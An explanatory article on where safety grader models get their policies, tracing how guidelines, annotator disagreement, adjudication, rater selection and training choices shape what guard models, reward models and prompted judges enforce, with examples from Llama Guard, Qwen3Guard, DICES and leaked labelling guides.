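# Whose safety policy a grader model enforces when it is trained on annotator judgments

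## What a safety grader is and where its policy can come from

A safety grader is a model that scores or classifies text for safety. Chatbot developers rely on graders because chatbots produce far more text than any staff could read. A grader can block a reply before it reaches the user, count how often a new model produces unsafe outputs in tests, or supply the score that another model learns from. In each role it applies a safety policy, a rule that sorts outputs into acceptable and unacceptable. Developers usually write instructions, have people or other models label examples, and train a language model to reproduce the labels, instead of programming the rule directly. As a result, the rule the grader learns may not match any rule that someone wrote down.

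Suppose a user mentions a school essay and asks a chatbot for statistics on self-harm. The chatbot gives national rates by age group and says which methods hospitals see most often, but doesn't include a helpline number. A rater, also called an annotator (a person who labels examples for training or testing, or a model used in place of one), must mark the reply safe or unsafe. Two careful raters could disagree. One marks it safe because the figures are public, the user gave an ordinary reason, and the reply contains no instructions. The other marks it unsafe because a person at risk could use the information on methods, the essay may be a pretext, and the chatbot could easily have included a helpline number.

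The same sentence can get different labels under different published rules. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early Meta grader of the same name. Its self-harm category covers "instructions or information on methods of self-harm", which plainly includes a ranking of methods. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a family of graders from the developers of the Qwen language models. The corresponding rule there covers "detailing methods", and whether a one-line ranking does that is a matter of opinion. Meta's rule also says that once a user expresses or implies an intent to self-harm, any reply without links to health resources is a violation, however supportive it is. The label therefore also depends on whether the rater thinks the essay story implies such an intent.

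Expert annotators also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies on mental health after a joint 90-minute calibration session. Only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected differences between the replies; the rest was rater disagreement and measurement error. Replies about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed. The researchers had picked the three for their different specialties and outlooks, so the result is not an estimate for psychiatrists in general. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a figure that looks better, with clinicians agreeing 71 to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, but two raters flipping coins would agree half the time.

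### Three forms of grader

A guard model is a language model that a developer has fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to classify text as safe or unsafe, often with a category of harm. Llama Guard takes in a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, a conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's message or the chatbot's reply. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" a line of codes for the categories violated. The probability it assigns to "unsafe" as the first word also serves as a score, so an operator can block text that scores above a chosen threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.1. Qwen3Guard has an additional verdict, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application, and the essay reply looks like a natural candidate for it. Whoever deploys the grader chooses whether controversial text counts as safe or unsafe.

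A reward model outputs a single number, which serves as the training signal for another model. Its training data usually consist of comparisons: a rater sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. The most common design, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns scores into predicted choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

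Here r is the score. If reply A scores 3 and reply B scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is about 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it. A reward model of this kind therefore orders replies but does not separate safe ones from unsafe ones. If a cutoff is needed, somebody has to choose it afterwards. A single score also doesn't show the reasons behind it. The essay reply could get the same low score for the missing helpline or for dull prose. *Open Rubric System* (2026) criticizes scalar scores in general for compressing differing preferences.

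A prompted judge is a language model, usually a general-purpose one, that receives a written policy and an item in its prompt and returns a verdict, with no further training by the operator. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) writes this as f(x | s), where x is the item and s is the safety definition. The operator can write any s without collecting judgments from raters, but the model has already been through safety training at the company that made it, and the effects of that training remain.

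### From guideline to training signal

The first source of a grader's policy is whoever writes it, usually the developer's own staff. OpenAI describes writing detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to ideal and undesired behaviour in sensitive conversations, and then reviewing its definitions with outside mental health experts. The company makes the final decision after the experts comment. The writers' choices can change the policy a great deal, because they determine which harms have a category at all and how much help counts as too much. Inan and colleagues acknowledge that the industry has no standard taxonomy and that theirs is a sample.

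Somebody then turns the policy into a guideline, which contains the instructions, definitions and examples that raters receive. In a small team, the person who sets the policy may also write the guideline. The guideline settles practical matters that the policy may not address, such as whether to judge the chatbot's reply alone or the whole exchange. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares this stage to legislation. It notes that a court can consult the record of how the legislature arrived at an unclear statute, whereas the published methods for training models on written principles leave no such record.

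The rater decides individual cases, including those nobody foresaw. For Llama Guard, the raters were Meta's in-house red team, who specialise in provoking bad behaviour from models. They labelled 13,997 prompts and replies, and only 96 of the replies fell under suicide and self-harm. A quarter of the data was held back for testing, which left roughly 70 such replies to train the grader on that category. The Qwen Team had more than 1.19 million samples and did much of the labelling by a vote among several of its own language models, with a small set of human labels as the reference. Replacing people with models does not remove this discretion. When Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, had five language models label replies about drugs and weapons, every pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20% of them.

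Adjudication is the procedure that turns several raters' conflicting labels into the one label used for training. Whoever chooses the procedure can change that label without changing the raters or the guideline. If two of three raters judge the essay reply safe, a majority vote makes it safe, but a rule that any single objection counts makes it unsafe. Some projects instead defer to a gold label, which they treat as correct, usually because experts or the developer's own staff supplied it.

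Engineers then train the grader, making two choices that don't look like policy decisions. They choose the base model, which is the pretrained language model they fine-tune, and the mix of training examples. In preliminary experiments, the Qwen Team found that changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples changed how much potentially harmful content the grader allowed and shifted its verdicts on borderline items, even though the wording of the policy stayed the same.

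Next, an engineer converts the verdicts into a training signal. The Qwen Team did this with one of its guard models to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning (a method in which a model tries out replies and becomes more likely to produce those that score highly). In the simplest version, the chatbot scored 1 if the guard model labelled both its reasoning and its final reply "safe", and 0 otherwise. The policy had reserved the label "controversial" for cases on which applications may reasonably differ, but this formula gave all of them a score of 0.

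The resulting chatbot may label data or become the base model for another grader, and the old labels usually stay available for the next project. Policy lock-in occurs when an old safety policy persists in new models because developers reused its labels or graders without review.

He and colleagues group these links into rule creation, rule application and enforcement, and observe that most technical research has focused on enforcement. But ambiguity enters during rule creation and application and passes into the training signal, so a better training algorithm only makes the model reproduce that ambiguity more faithfully.

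### Written, annotator and learned policy

By the end of the chain there are three rules. The written policy is the safety policy as set down in a guideline, specification or prompt. The annotator policy is the rule a rater's labels actually follow, whether or not it matches the guideline; Oesterling and colleagues define it as the implicit rules by which a person labels data. The learned policy is the rule a trained grader's verdicts actually follow. In the essay case, the written policy might prohibit information on methods, while a rater's own rule might be that public statistics are fine for students. The grader, trained on a few dozen examples in which safe replies happened to include a helpline, might have learned to flag any mention of self-harm that comes without a phone number.

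Sometimes annotators have hardly any written policy to follow. For its early work on harmlessness, Anthropic largely let crowdworkers "use their own intuitions" about what harmful means, as quoted in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025). Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each pair of replies in the harmlessness comparisons from that work, and in a similar dataset from Peking University, under 21 principles, one at a time. When at least one principle favoured a reply and none favoured its rival, the human annotators still chose the rival in 28.9% of pairs in the Anthropic data and 14.4% in the Peking data.

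These numbers support the view that the labels follow a rule that a sensible-looking list of principles fails to capture. They don't measure rater error, because the raters never saw the 21 principles, which the researchers borrowed from another project, and GPT-4o's reading of a principle is itself a judgment. The reward models that the researchers trained on the human labels learned a good part of that rule, so in these experiments the learned policy was fairly close to the annotator policy. When the researchers ranked the principles by how often each prevailed in a conflict, the reward models put only 14 to 21% of pairs of principles in the opposite order from the human raters.

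A prompted judge can also fail by not adapting to the policy it is given. Alloula and colleagues gave 13 judges safety definitions that departed from the usual ones and found that the judges mostly kept their earlier boundary between safe and unsafe. The study measured steerability, which is how far a grader's verdicts change when its written policy changes. If a grader has low steerability, an operator can edit the policy and still get much the same verdicts.

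By definition, every grader enforces the policy it learned. It is harder to determine where that policy matches the written policy, where it matches the habits of particular raters, where it matches neither, and whose choices led to each outcome.

### Why raters disagree

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement and illustrate all three with DICES, a public dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations between users and a chatbot.

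Some raters misunderstand the task. The DICES raters were supposed to judge the chatbot's reply, but some marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user had said something harmful, even if the reply was fine. The remedy is clearer instructions, better training and quality checks, and probably a fresh round of labels. (Oesterling and colleagues inferred the mistake from patterns in the labels. A rater who understood the task perfectly, and who thinks a chatbot should never keep talking to a user like that, could leave a similar pattern.)

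Other disagreements come from ambiguous wording in the policy. When a user said something objectionable, the chatbot in DICES often changed the subject or asked a friendly follow-up question. The experts marked such replies as safe in their gold labels. Some raters thought that changing the subject left the remark unchallenged, or that the question encouraged more remarks like it, and the policy did not clearly cover either case. More training would not help these raters, because they had understood the policy as written, so its author has to clarify the wording.

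The remaining source of disagreement is a difference in values. Raters can agree on what the task is and what the words mean, and still disagree about what is harmful. In DICES, raters of different ages and levels of education followed partly different rules. Rewording can't resolve this kind of disagreement. Someone with the authority to decide has to deliberate and either choose whose view the grader will follow or find a way to keep several views in the data.

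A developer who mistakes a difference in values for carelessness will retrain or dismiss the raters who dissent. The resulting dataset will be more consistent but represent fewer people. Errors will stay in the dataset if the developer mistakes a misreading of the task for a valuable perspective. Majority voting, the usual practice, treats these three sources of disagreement alike.

Ambiguity is hard to separate from values, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge, because clarifying a rule often means making a value choice. An author could add to the ban on information about methods that aggregate statistics are exempt, or that they are not. Either sentence would end the confusion over the essay reply, but choosing one requires weighing the student's interest in an answer against the safety of someone else who sends the same message. Vague wording may even be deliberate. Ambiguity helps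 legislators agree on a statute, as He and colleagues note, because each can read a preferred meaning into it, and the same is presumably true of a committee drafting a safety policy.

The study by Jafari and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell a conflict of values from a gap in the rating form. On one item, psychiatrists rated how clearly a reply set out the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist gave high marks only to replies that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional, and so scored 332 of the 360 replies at 2 out of 5. Another was satisfied if a reply did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 replies that this second psychiatrist scored at 4, the first scored 163 at 2. Jafari and colleagues treat this as a conflict of values, and the interviews support that reading. It also looks like a gap in the form, because adding a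 sentence that required the explicit reminder would probably have brought the scores together. The agreement statistics would then have looked excellent, but the data would no longer have shown the second psychiatrist's view.

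## Writing the labelling guideline

The writer of a labelling guideline has to choose between asking raters what they themselves find harmful and asking them to apply the writer's rule. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls these descriptive and prescriptive annotation.

The choice changes what a label means. Under descriptive annotation, "unsafe" on the essay reply means that this rater finds the reply unsafe. If 30 of 100 raters choose that label, 30% is an estimate of the share of some population that would object, provided the raters represent that population and there are enough of them. Collecting that many labels per example is expensive. One project that Röttger and colleagues cite collected labels from 641 people, but for only 15 examples. Under prescriptive annotation, "unsafe" means that the reply breaks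 the written rule, and raters should apply the rule even if they find it silly.

The choice between having annotators apply one rule and surveying their opinions also determines which of their disagreements count as faults. A guideline author who wants one rule applied tries to remove all disagreement, including disagreement that comes from different values. A survey of opinions is meant to record those differences in values.

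A company that wants a grader to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels. Descriptive labels suit a company that wants to know how many of its users would object to a reply. Röttger and colleagues mainly criticise datasets whose creators never chose between the two, so that the labels mix annotators' opinions with rules. A grader trained on such labels enforces a mixture that nobody could write down as a policy.

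In one experiment, 60 people split into three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts under different instructions. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition. Average agreement was 93.7% with the detailed guidelines, 73.9% for personal feelings and 72.5% with the short definition. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at the level expected from chance and 1 when it is complete, was 0.78, 0.20 and 0.15 respectively.

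Raters who had only a short definition agreed with each other no more than raters who had none, probably because they fell back on their own views. This should worry guideline authors, because a definition looks like a rule. High agreement doesn't make a rule good, since detailed guidelines could get twenty people to agree on a terrible policy, but outsiders can at least read a written rule and object to it.

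### Judging features and judging violations

An author who wants consistent labels may be tempted to break the rule into factual questions. Does the reply name a method of self-harm? Does it include a helpline number? Raters answer yes or no, and software works out the verdict. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this gives the same result as asking people directly whether something breaks the rule. (They call the factual questions "descriptive", but in a different sense from Röttger and colleagues, so "factual" is clearer here.)

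The researchers invented four codes: a dress code for an office or school, a school meal policy, a rule on dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for comments on a discussion forum. Each code listed three features, any one of which made an item a violation. For example, a school meal violated the policy if it was high in sugar, contained a lot of fried food, or had less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables. For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people labelled every item in each condition. The researchers recruited 3,373 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

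In the factual condition, participants never saw the rule. They marked whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted the item as a violation if they marked any as present. In the normative condition, participants read the rule, judged whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their judgment. Logically, the two procedures should identify the same violations.

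For all four codes, the factual condition produced more violations than the condition in which people judged violations themselves. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. The share of items whose labels differed significantly between the conditions ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals, and was 63.3% for the meals people disagreed about most. The any-of-three formula can't fully explain these differences, because people reported 11 of the 12 features less often when they were also judging a violation. For example, people seem to see a dog as smaller when calling it large would keep it out of the building.

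The researchers also tested whether the gap arose because the people judging violations knew more about the situation. In another condition, participants answered the factual questions but also learned the setting, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school. A gap remained for every code, and for comments the share of items with significantly different labels rose from about 4% to 10%.

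The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new items against the normative labels. For all four codes, the models trained on factual labels were less accurate and more often flagged items that people had judged acceptable. On average, accuracy fell by as much as it did when 20 to 40% of the training labels were corrupted or 50 to 95% of the data was discarded. On the comments, switching a small model to normative labels raised accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the factual labels and using a bigger model raised it by 2.1%.

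The models were harsher because they were trained on labels that recorded more violations. It is less certain why people label more harshly in the factual condition. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation, that people judging violations give the benefit of the doubt in close cases because a wrong finding of violation may hurt somebody, whereas a factual error only misdescribes the world. They ruled out two other explanations, finding no significant difference between asking about "compliance" and "violation", or between having participants judge the features before and after the verdict.

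It is unknown how large the effect would be for chatbot replies. The forum comments are the closest match, and they had the smallest share of changed labels. A chatbot's reply also has no human author to punish, although a user who gets a needless refusal does lose something. Still, the direction of the error should concern anyone who derives verdicts from checklists, including those who use rule-based rewards, which combine a model's answers to such questions into a training score. A simple precaution is to show raters the rule, ask for the verdict, and then ask which features justified it.

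This advice assumes that the raters' direct judgment is the standard to reproduce, which is not always the case. If the company means its policy to treat any mention of a method as a violation, then a rater who gives the benefit of the doubt is departing from the policy, and the harsher labels follow it more closely.

### Who writes the guidelines

In two well-known early projects, much of the policy came from the raters rather than a detailed rulebook. Anthropic let crowdworkers use their own intuitions when labelling its data on helpfulness and harmlessness. The company hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset (quoted in Buyl and colleagues). This was close to descriptive annotation, except that the crowdworkers were not a sample of any public the company had set out to represent. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model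 that preceded ChatGPT, one of OpenAI's four criteria for selecting labellers was agreement with its own researchers. The researchers' judgment therefore entered the labels through hiring, and a reader of the guideline would not see it.

Since 2025, leaks and careless file sharing have exposed some much longer documents. The most detailed account concerns Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Reuters reviewed the document in August 2025, and Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* reports the findings. The standards ran to more than 200 pages and defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. No individual authors are named. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, approved the standards.

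These standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They banned hate speech but made an exception for statements demeaning people for their protected characteristics. Meta confirmed the document was authentic. Its spokesman called the examples about children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said the company had removed them. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had raised, and it declined to provide the updated version. Senator Markey's office objected in a letter that Meta had used the guidelines internally and revised them only after the press obtained them.

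If the spokesman was right, Meta had two contradictory written policies, and contractors had the one with the examples. Raters rely on examples when a rule is unclear, so they can end up applying an erroneous example as if it were the policy. The standards also came with a warning that they did not necessarily reflect "ideal or even preferable" outputs. An "acceptable" label therefore meant only that Meta would tolerate the reply. Anyone who reused such labels to teach a model what a good reply looks like would be misreading them.

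Surge AI, a company that hires contractors to label data for AI developers, left an 83-page guide called "Updated Safety Guidance" open to anyone with the link. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) does not name anyone who wrote or approved the guide. Surge took the guide offline after the magazine contacted it, and described the guide as "several years old" and purely for internal research. That description seems inconsistent with the guide itself, which was last updated in July 2024, a year before the story, and includes an explanation to data workers that chatbots may now do more than before.

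One passage tells raters that if they mark things unsafe which they personally think are fine, they may be "misreading the rules or overthinking it". The guideline is prescriptive, but here it uses the rater's own opinion as a check on unsafe labels. It has no matching warning for raters who find a permitted reply appalling. This would tilt the labels towards permissiveness even if every rule in the guide were neutral.

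Inc. lists Google and OpenAI among Surge's clients, and Futurism's retelling of the story mentions Anthropic's Claude, but neither article establishes which model, if any, was trained on labels made under Surge's guide. In a separate case, Surge had compiled a list of websites that contractors working on Anthropic's models should use or avoid. beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used* quotes Anthropic's response that the vendor had made the list "without our involvement". The response suggests that instructions can reach the raters on a developer's project without the developer having seen them, which would make a grader's policy harder to trace.

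Scale AI, a competitor of Surge, had a similar lapse. Ticong (2025) reports in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* that Business Insider reviewed dozens of publicly accessible Google Docs with training materials for Meta, Google, and xAI projects, and that outsiders could edit some of the files. Scale began restricting access after the report, according to Inc. A file's connection to a client project doesn't show whether Scale's staff or the client wrote its instructions, who approved them, or whether the resulting labels were used in a released model.

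OpenAI's own contractors also work from guides. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked instructions for contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wants and rate several candidate replies. In one guide, an excellent reply should be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The guide tells reviewers to escalate tasks "with potential safety concerns", which leaves each reviewer to decide what counts as one. OpenAI's reply to Cox concerned privacy. A filter is meant to remove personal information before the contractors see a conversation, but the company acknowledges that the filter makes mistakes.

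### The discretion that rules leave

Even a 200-page guideline can't cover every conversation, so some decisions are left to the rater's judgment. Buyl and colleagues call this latitude alignment discretion and compare it with a judge's discretion. When all the principles that bear on two replies favour the same one, the rater in theory has nothing left to decide. When principles conflict, the rater has to choose which one takes priority. When no principle favours either reply, the principles can't explain the rater's choice.

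In the two datasets studied, principles conflicted in only 15 to 20% of pairs. When principles conflicted, raters on the Anthropic data tended to favor rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty over being helpful or protecting free speech, but no principle always took priority.

Anyone who tries to remove this discretion by writing a more detailed guideline faces a trade-off. Adding principles covers more cases but creates more conflicts between principles, while narrowing them reduces conflicts but leaves more cases uncovered. Courts have the same problem, and they handle it with published reasons, appeals and precedents that build up slowly. A rater's choice between two replies comes with none of these, and a model trained on that choice can repeat it in millions of conversations.

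The question raters are asked can also change the result. For the Peking University dataset, people judged which reply was better in general, which was more helpful and which was safer. The ranking of principles based on the general judgments was somewhat closer to the one based on helpfulness (26% of pairs of principles were in the opposite order) than to the one based on safety (32%). The margins of error overlap, so this is only weak evidence, but someone who wants safety labels and writes a guideline asking for the "better" reply may get labels about helpfulness instead.

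Outsiders can look for such gaps when a specification is published. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and OpenAI uses it as a shared framework for training and evaluation, so an unclear clause can affect the labels. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), some of them at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had language models write more than 410,000 requests that each put two values in conflict. One was for a thrilling story about 14-year-olds shoplifting, without any moral lesson. Twelve models answered the requests. Three judge models then read the whole Model Spec and decided whether the replies of five OpenAI models complied with it.

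All five replies failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of requests where the OpenAI models had differed strongly from each other. If five quite different replies all break the rules, perhaps no reply could have kept them. Zhang and colleagues describe a request for risky information with a plausible research use. Answering it conflicts with the safety restrictions, and refusing it conflicts with the instruction to assume best intentions.

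The requests were designed to cause trouble, so the percentages don't show what happens in ordinary use. The Model Spec and the models also change on separate schedules, as *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) points out, and there is no public record of which version of the spec each model was trained on. Five models might also fail together because they all learned an older rule.

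The disagreement among the judges is better evidence of ambiguity, since all three read the same text. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of replies as non-compliant or ambiguous, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36%. Their kappa was 0.42, far below what Röttger and colleagues' raters reached with detailed guidelines, though the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot supplied it. o3 accepted this because nothing in the curriculum was false, while Claude classed the omission itself as a breach of factual accuracy. An author could settle this with one sentence about omissions, but someone would first have to decide what a parent may ask a chatbot to leave out.

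A rule can also be clear but too coarse. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm. The judges passed every response, although some suggested other ways to stay safe and others suggested none.

### Asking the public

If guidelines involve this many value choices, it seems reasonable to ask more people about them. OpenAI described pilot studies with about 1,000 people in February 2025, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a fuller attempt that August. About 1,000 participants in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on contested subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four candidate replies and explained their ranking. A reasoning model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, which the participants did not read, and the researchers looked at where its rankings differed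 from the participants'.

They agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. To develop proposed changes from these disagreements, the researchers used a model to search for patterns and test new wording, while a researcher read the responses and drafted proposals by hand. The researcher noticed that participants wanted the chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. It says that changes to the Spec's highest-authority rules are the least likely to be adopted.

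The 80% figure is less reassuring than it looks. OpenAI chose the prompts, and participants had to be able to read English. The model that stood in for the Spec had also been trained on human preferences, and OpenAI acknowledges that this probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect that training rather than the Spec itself.

Participants gave descriptive labels, meaning their own preferences about particular replies. OpenAI converted these into prescriptive rules and never showed participants the final proposals. Someone who prefers an explicit reply to one request for erotica hasn't necessarily endorsed a rule for every such request, and OpenAI notes that participants were not weighing considerations such as children's safety. The exercise gives the public a say in what OpenAI considers, but OpenAI still decides the rules.

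### Rewriting a vague clause

Almost everyone would agree with a draft guideline such as "Replies must not help with break-ins," but two raters could repeatedly apply it in opposite ways.

The guideline's author might begin by telling raters to judge the reply and not the user's message. Raters will then pass a harmless reply even if the user has just boasted about a burglary. With this instruction, the author makes a value choice that a chatbot may keep talking to such a person without rebuking them.

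The author next has to define "help". It could cover only instructions specific enough to follow, such as a technique for defeating a particular kind of lock, and leave out general explanations, such as that burglars look for unsecured entrances. That definition allows burglars a little help for the sake of novelists, shop owners and householders. An author who thought any help to burglars was unacceptable would ban general explanations too.

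The guideline also has to deal with intent. Surge's guide has the chatbot refuse "how do I break into an office building?" but answer "how do people break into office buildings?" in general terms. Raters can apply this distinction easily, but a burglar can get around it just as easily, and it penalises a locked-out office worker who phrases the question naturally. Our author decides to treat both wordings alike, and to forbid even general explanations once a user has stated a plan to enter without permission. This presumes good faith, so a burglar who doesn't mention his plan will still get an answer.

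The locked-out worker still can't get instructions. An exception for people who say they have a right to enter would save honest users from paying for a locksmith, but the chatbot can't check the claim. Adding the exception puts honest users' convenience above the harm that liars could do.

The author also has to say what raters should do when they can't decide. "If in doubt, mark unsafe" is common sense to a lawyer, but it makes users bear the cost of the author's vagueness, in the form of needless refusals. An "unclear" label puts the cost on the author, who has to read the cases and rule on them. With that choice made, the clause reads:

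> Judge the reply, not the user's message. Mark it unsafe if it gives instructions for getting past a lock, alarm or guard that are specific enough to follow, unless the user says they have a right to enter. General explanations of how break-ins happen are safe, however the user words the question, unless the user has said they plan to enter without permission. If these rules do not settle the case, mark it "unclear" and write down what is missing.

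A rater could still bring the author a case in which a user asks how people usually get past the alarm at a named jewellery shop, and the reply describes alarms in general. The user has named a target but stated no plan, so the author has to decide whether naming a target counts as stating a plan, and add the case to the guideline as an example with the answer.

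## Choosing the raters

Even a carefully worded clause on break-ins leaves raters to decide whether a user who names a jewellery shop has stated a plan. Careful raters may disagree, so the choice of raters partly determines the policy the grader enforces. Developers often set conditions such as country, language and a passing score on a test, and leave recruitment to a vendor (a company or online marketplace that supplies workers).

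*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their methods, reports that 53% were in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. Three quarters were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. OpenAI released no comparable description of the raters for GPT-4.

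Smaller projects may use raters who are easy to recruit. For the safety classifier in *Paved with True Intents* (2026), six students aged about 20 to 25 labelled prompts as part of a university course. They were given the hard cases, which a group of models had assigned a harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65. After a joint pilot of 30 prompts, each student labelled a separate set of these cases, about 320 on average. If one student was unusually strict, that student's labels would be too, and nobody could tell this from the data.

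When raters for different languages are recruited through different channels, a difference between their ratings could come from the language or from the people. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark that covers several countries, has this problem in Korea, where a vendor supplied the raters for the English prompts and a research partner supplied those for the Korean versions. In Singapore, nine Malay speakers and six Tamil speakers judged what was safe in the local legal and social context, and six people are very few to represent a community.

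Published accounts include little about pay, although it presumably affects who takes the work and how long they spend on each item. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports only that Google's contractors received a standard wage that complied with living wage laws. It gives no amounts, citing privacy.

### Screening by agreement

OpenAI screened applicants for the InstructGPT rating work by checking how closely they agreed with its researchers when flagging sensitive content and ranking replies. It used a soft cutoff of 75% agreement and made the final choice subjectively. It also wanted a team that could recognise sensitive speech about a range of groups.

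A developer has good reason to test applicants, because some people click through tasks without reading them. Disagreeing with the researchers is a fair sign of carelessness when the item is clear, but may only reflect a different opinion when the item is contested. A single agreement score can't distinguish the two.

Suppose a test has 100 items, of which 60 are clear to anyone paying attention and 40 are matters of opinion. Two careful applicants both get the 60 clear items right. One agrees with the researchers on 36 of the contested items and scores 96. The other agrees on 12, scores 72 and fails a 75% cutoff. The raters who pass will later agree well with each other and with the developer's staff, because the developer selected them for that agreement.

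OpenAI's researchers reported a related problem in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They sent Scale AI instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labelled themselves, and found that low agreement made quality control difficult. They also called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same workers who had trained it. A good result shows that the model has learned to please those workers, but not that their judgments capture what the developer cares about.

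A developer can check that raters are paying attention without screening them for their opinions. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, hid five plainly inoffensive comments among the 40 that each participant rated, and removed anyone who failed the check. Someone who calls such a comment offensive probably isn't reading, whatever their politics. This wouldn't catch a rater who reads carefully but misunderstands the rule, so a developer who wants one rule applied also needs harder items whose answers follow from the written guideline. If applicants can only pass by guessing what the researchers think, the test adds an unwritten policy.

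### The DICES dataset

Most annotation projects collect three to five ratings per item, which is too few to see whether groups of raters differ. Google researchers built DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), a dataset with many more. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two sets of conversations, both drawn from 8,000 in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies.

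The larger set has 990 conversations. Google recruited 173 raters in India and the United States, and each rated part of the set, so each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. The smaller set has 350 conversations, and 123 raters, all in the United States, rated every one. Google aimed to recruit equal numbers of these raters from 12 groups, formed by crossing three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories (Asian, Black, Latino and White). Some raters turned out to be multiracial, and the youngest age band was by far the largest.

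Raters of the smaller set judged the chatbot's last reply on 16 safety questions covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and Google's content policy. A single "yes" made the overall rating "unsafe". About 60% of the overall ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

Papers give different rater counts for these 350 conversations. Google removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, so its own analyses use 104. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) started with all 123 and removed only the 11 who disagreed with the majority more than 80% of the time, leaving 112. Homan and colleagues report 252 because they combine both sets.

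These exclusions can also remove opinions. According to Homan and colleagues, one sign Google looked for was an unusually high rate of disagreement with other raters. Staff inspected the person's answers by hand before deciding whether to exclude the rater. That is a sensible precaution, but somebody with a rare and sincere view was still more likely to be inspected.

The smaller set also has gold labels from Google's in-house safety experts, who define guidelines for raters. One expert labelled each conversation and a pool of five checked the label. The gold label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. On 30% of all conversations, the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and on 4% the reverse happened. The crowd was more lenient even though a single "yes" out of 16 made a rating unsafe.

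A rater who always sided with the crowd's majority would therefore match the gold labels on 66% of conversations. This typical rater would fail a screening test with a cutoff like OpenAI's 75%. OpenAI's test used different material, so the comparison is only illustrative, and the experts may have noticed dangers that the crowd missed. Still, a company that screened this pool against these gold labels would hire the stricter raters.

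### What the demographic analyses found

In one DICES conversation, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe and 35 called it safe. Homan and colleagues report that 70% of the 23 Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. A majority vote of three raters drawn at random would have about a 30% chance of labeling the reply "unsafe" if all three came from this group of White raters, and nearly an 80% chance if they came from the group of Black raters.

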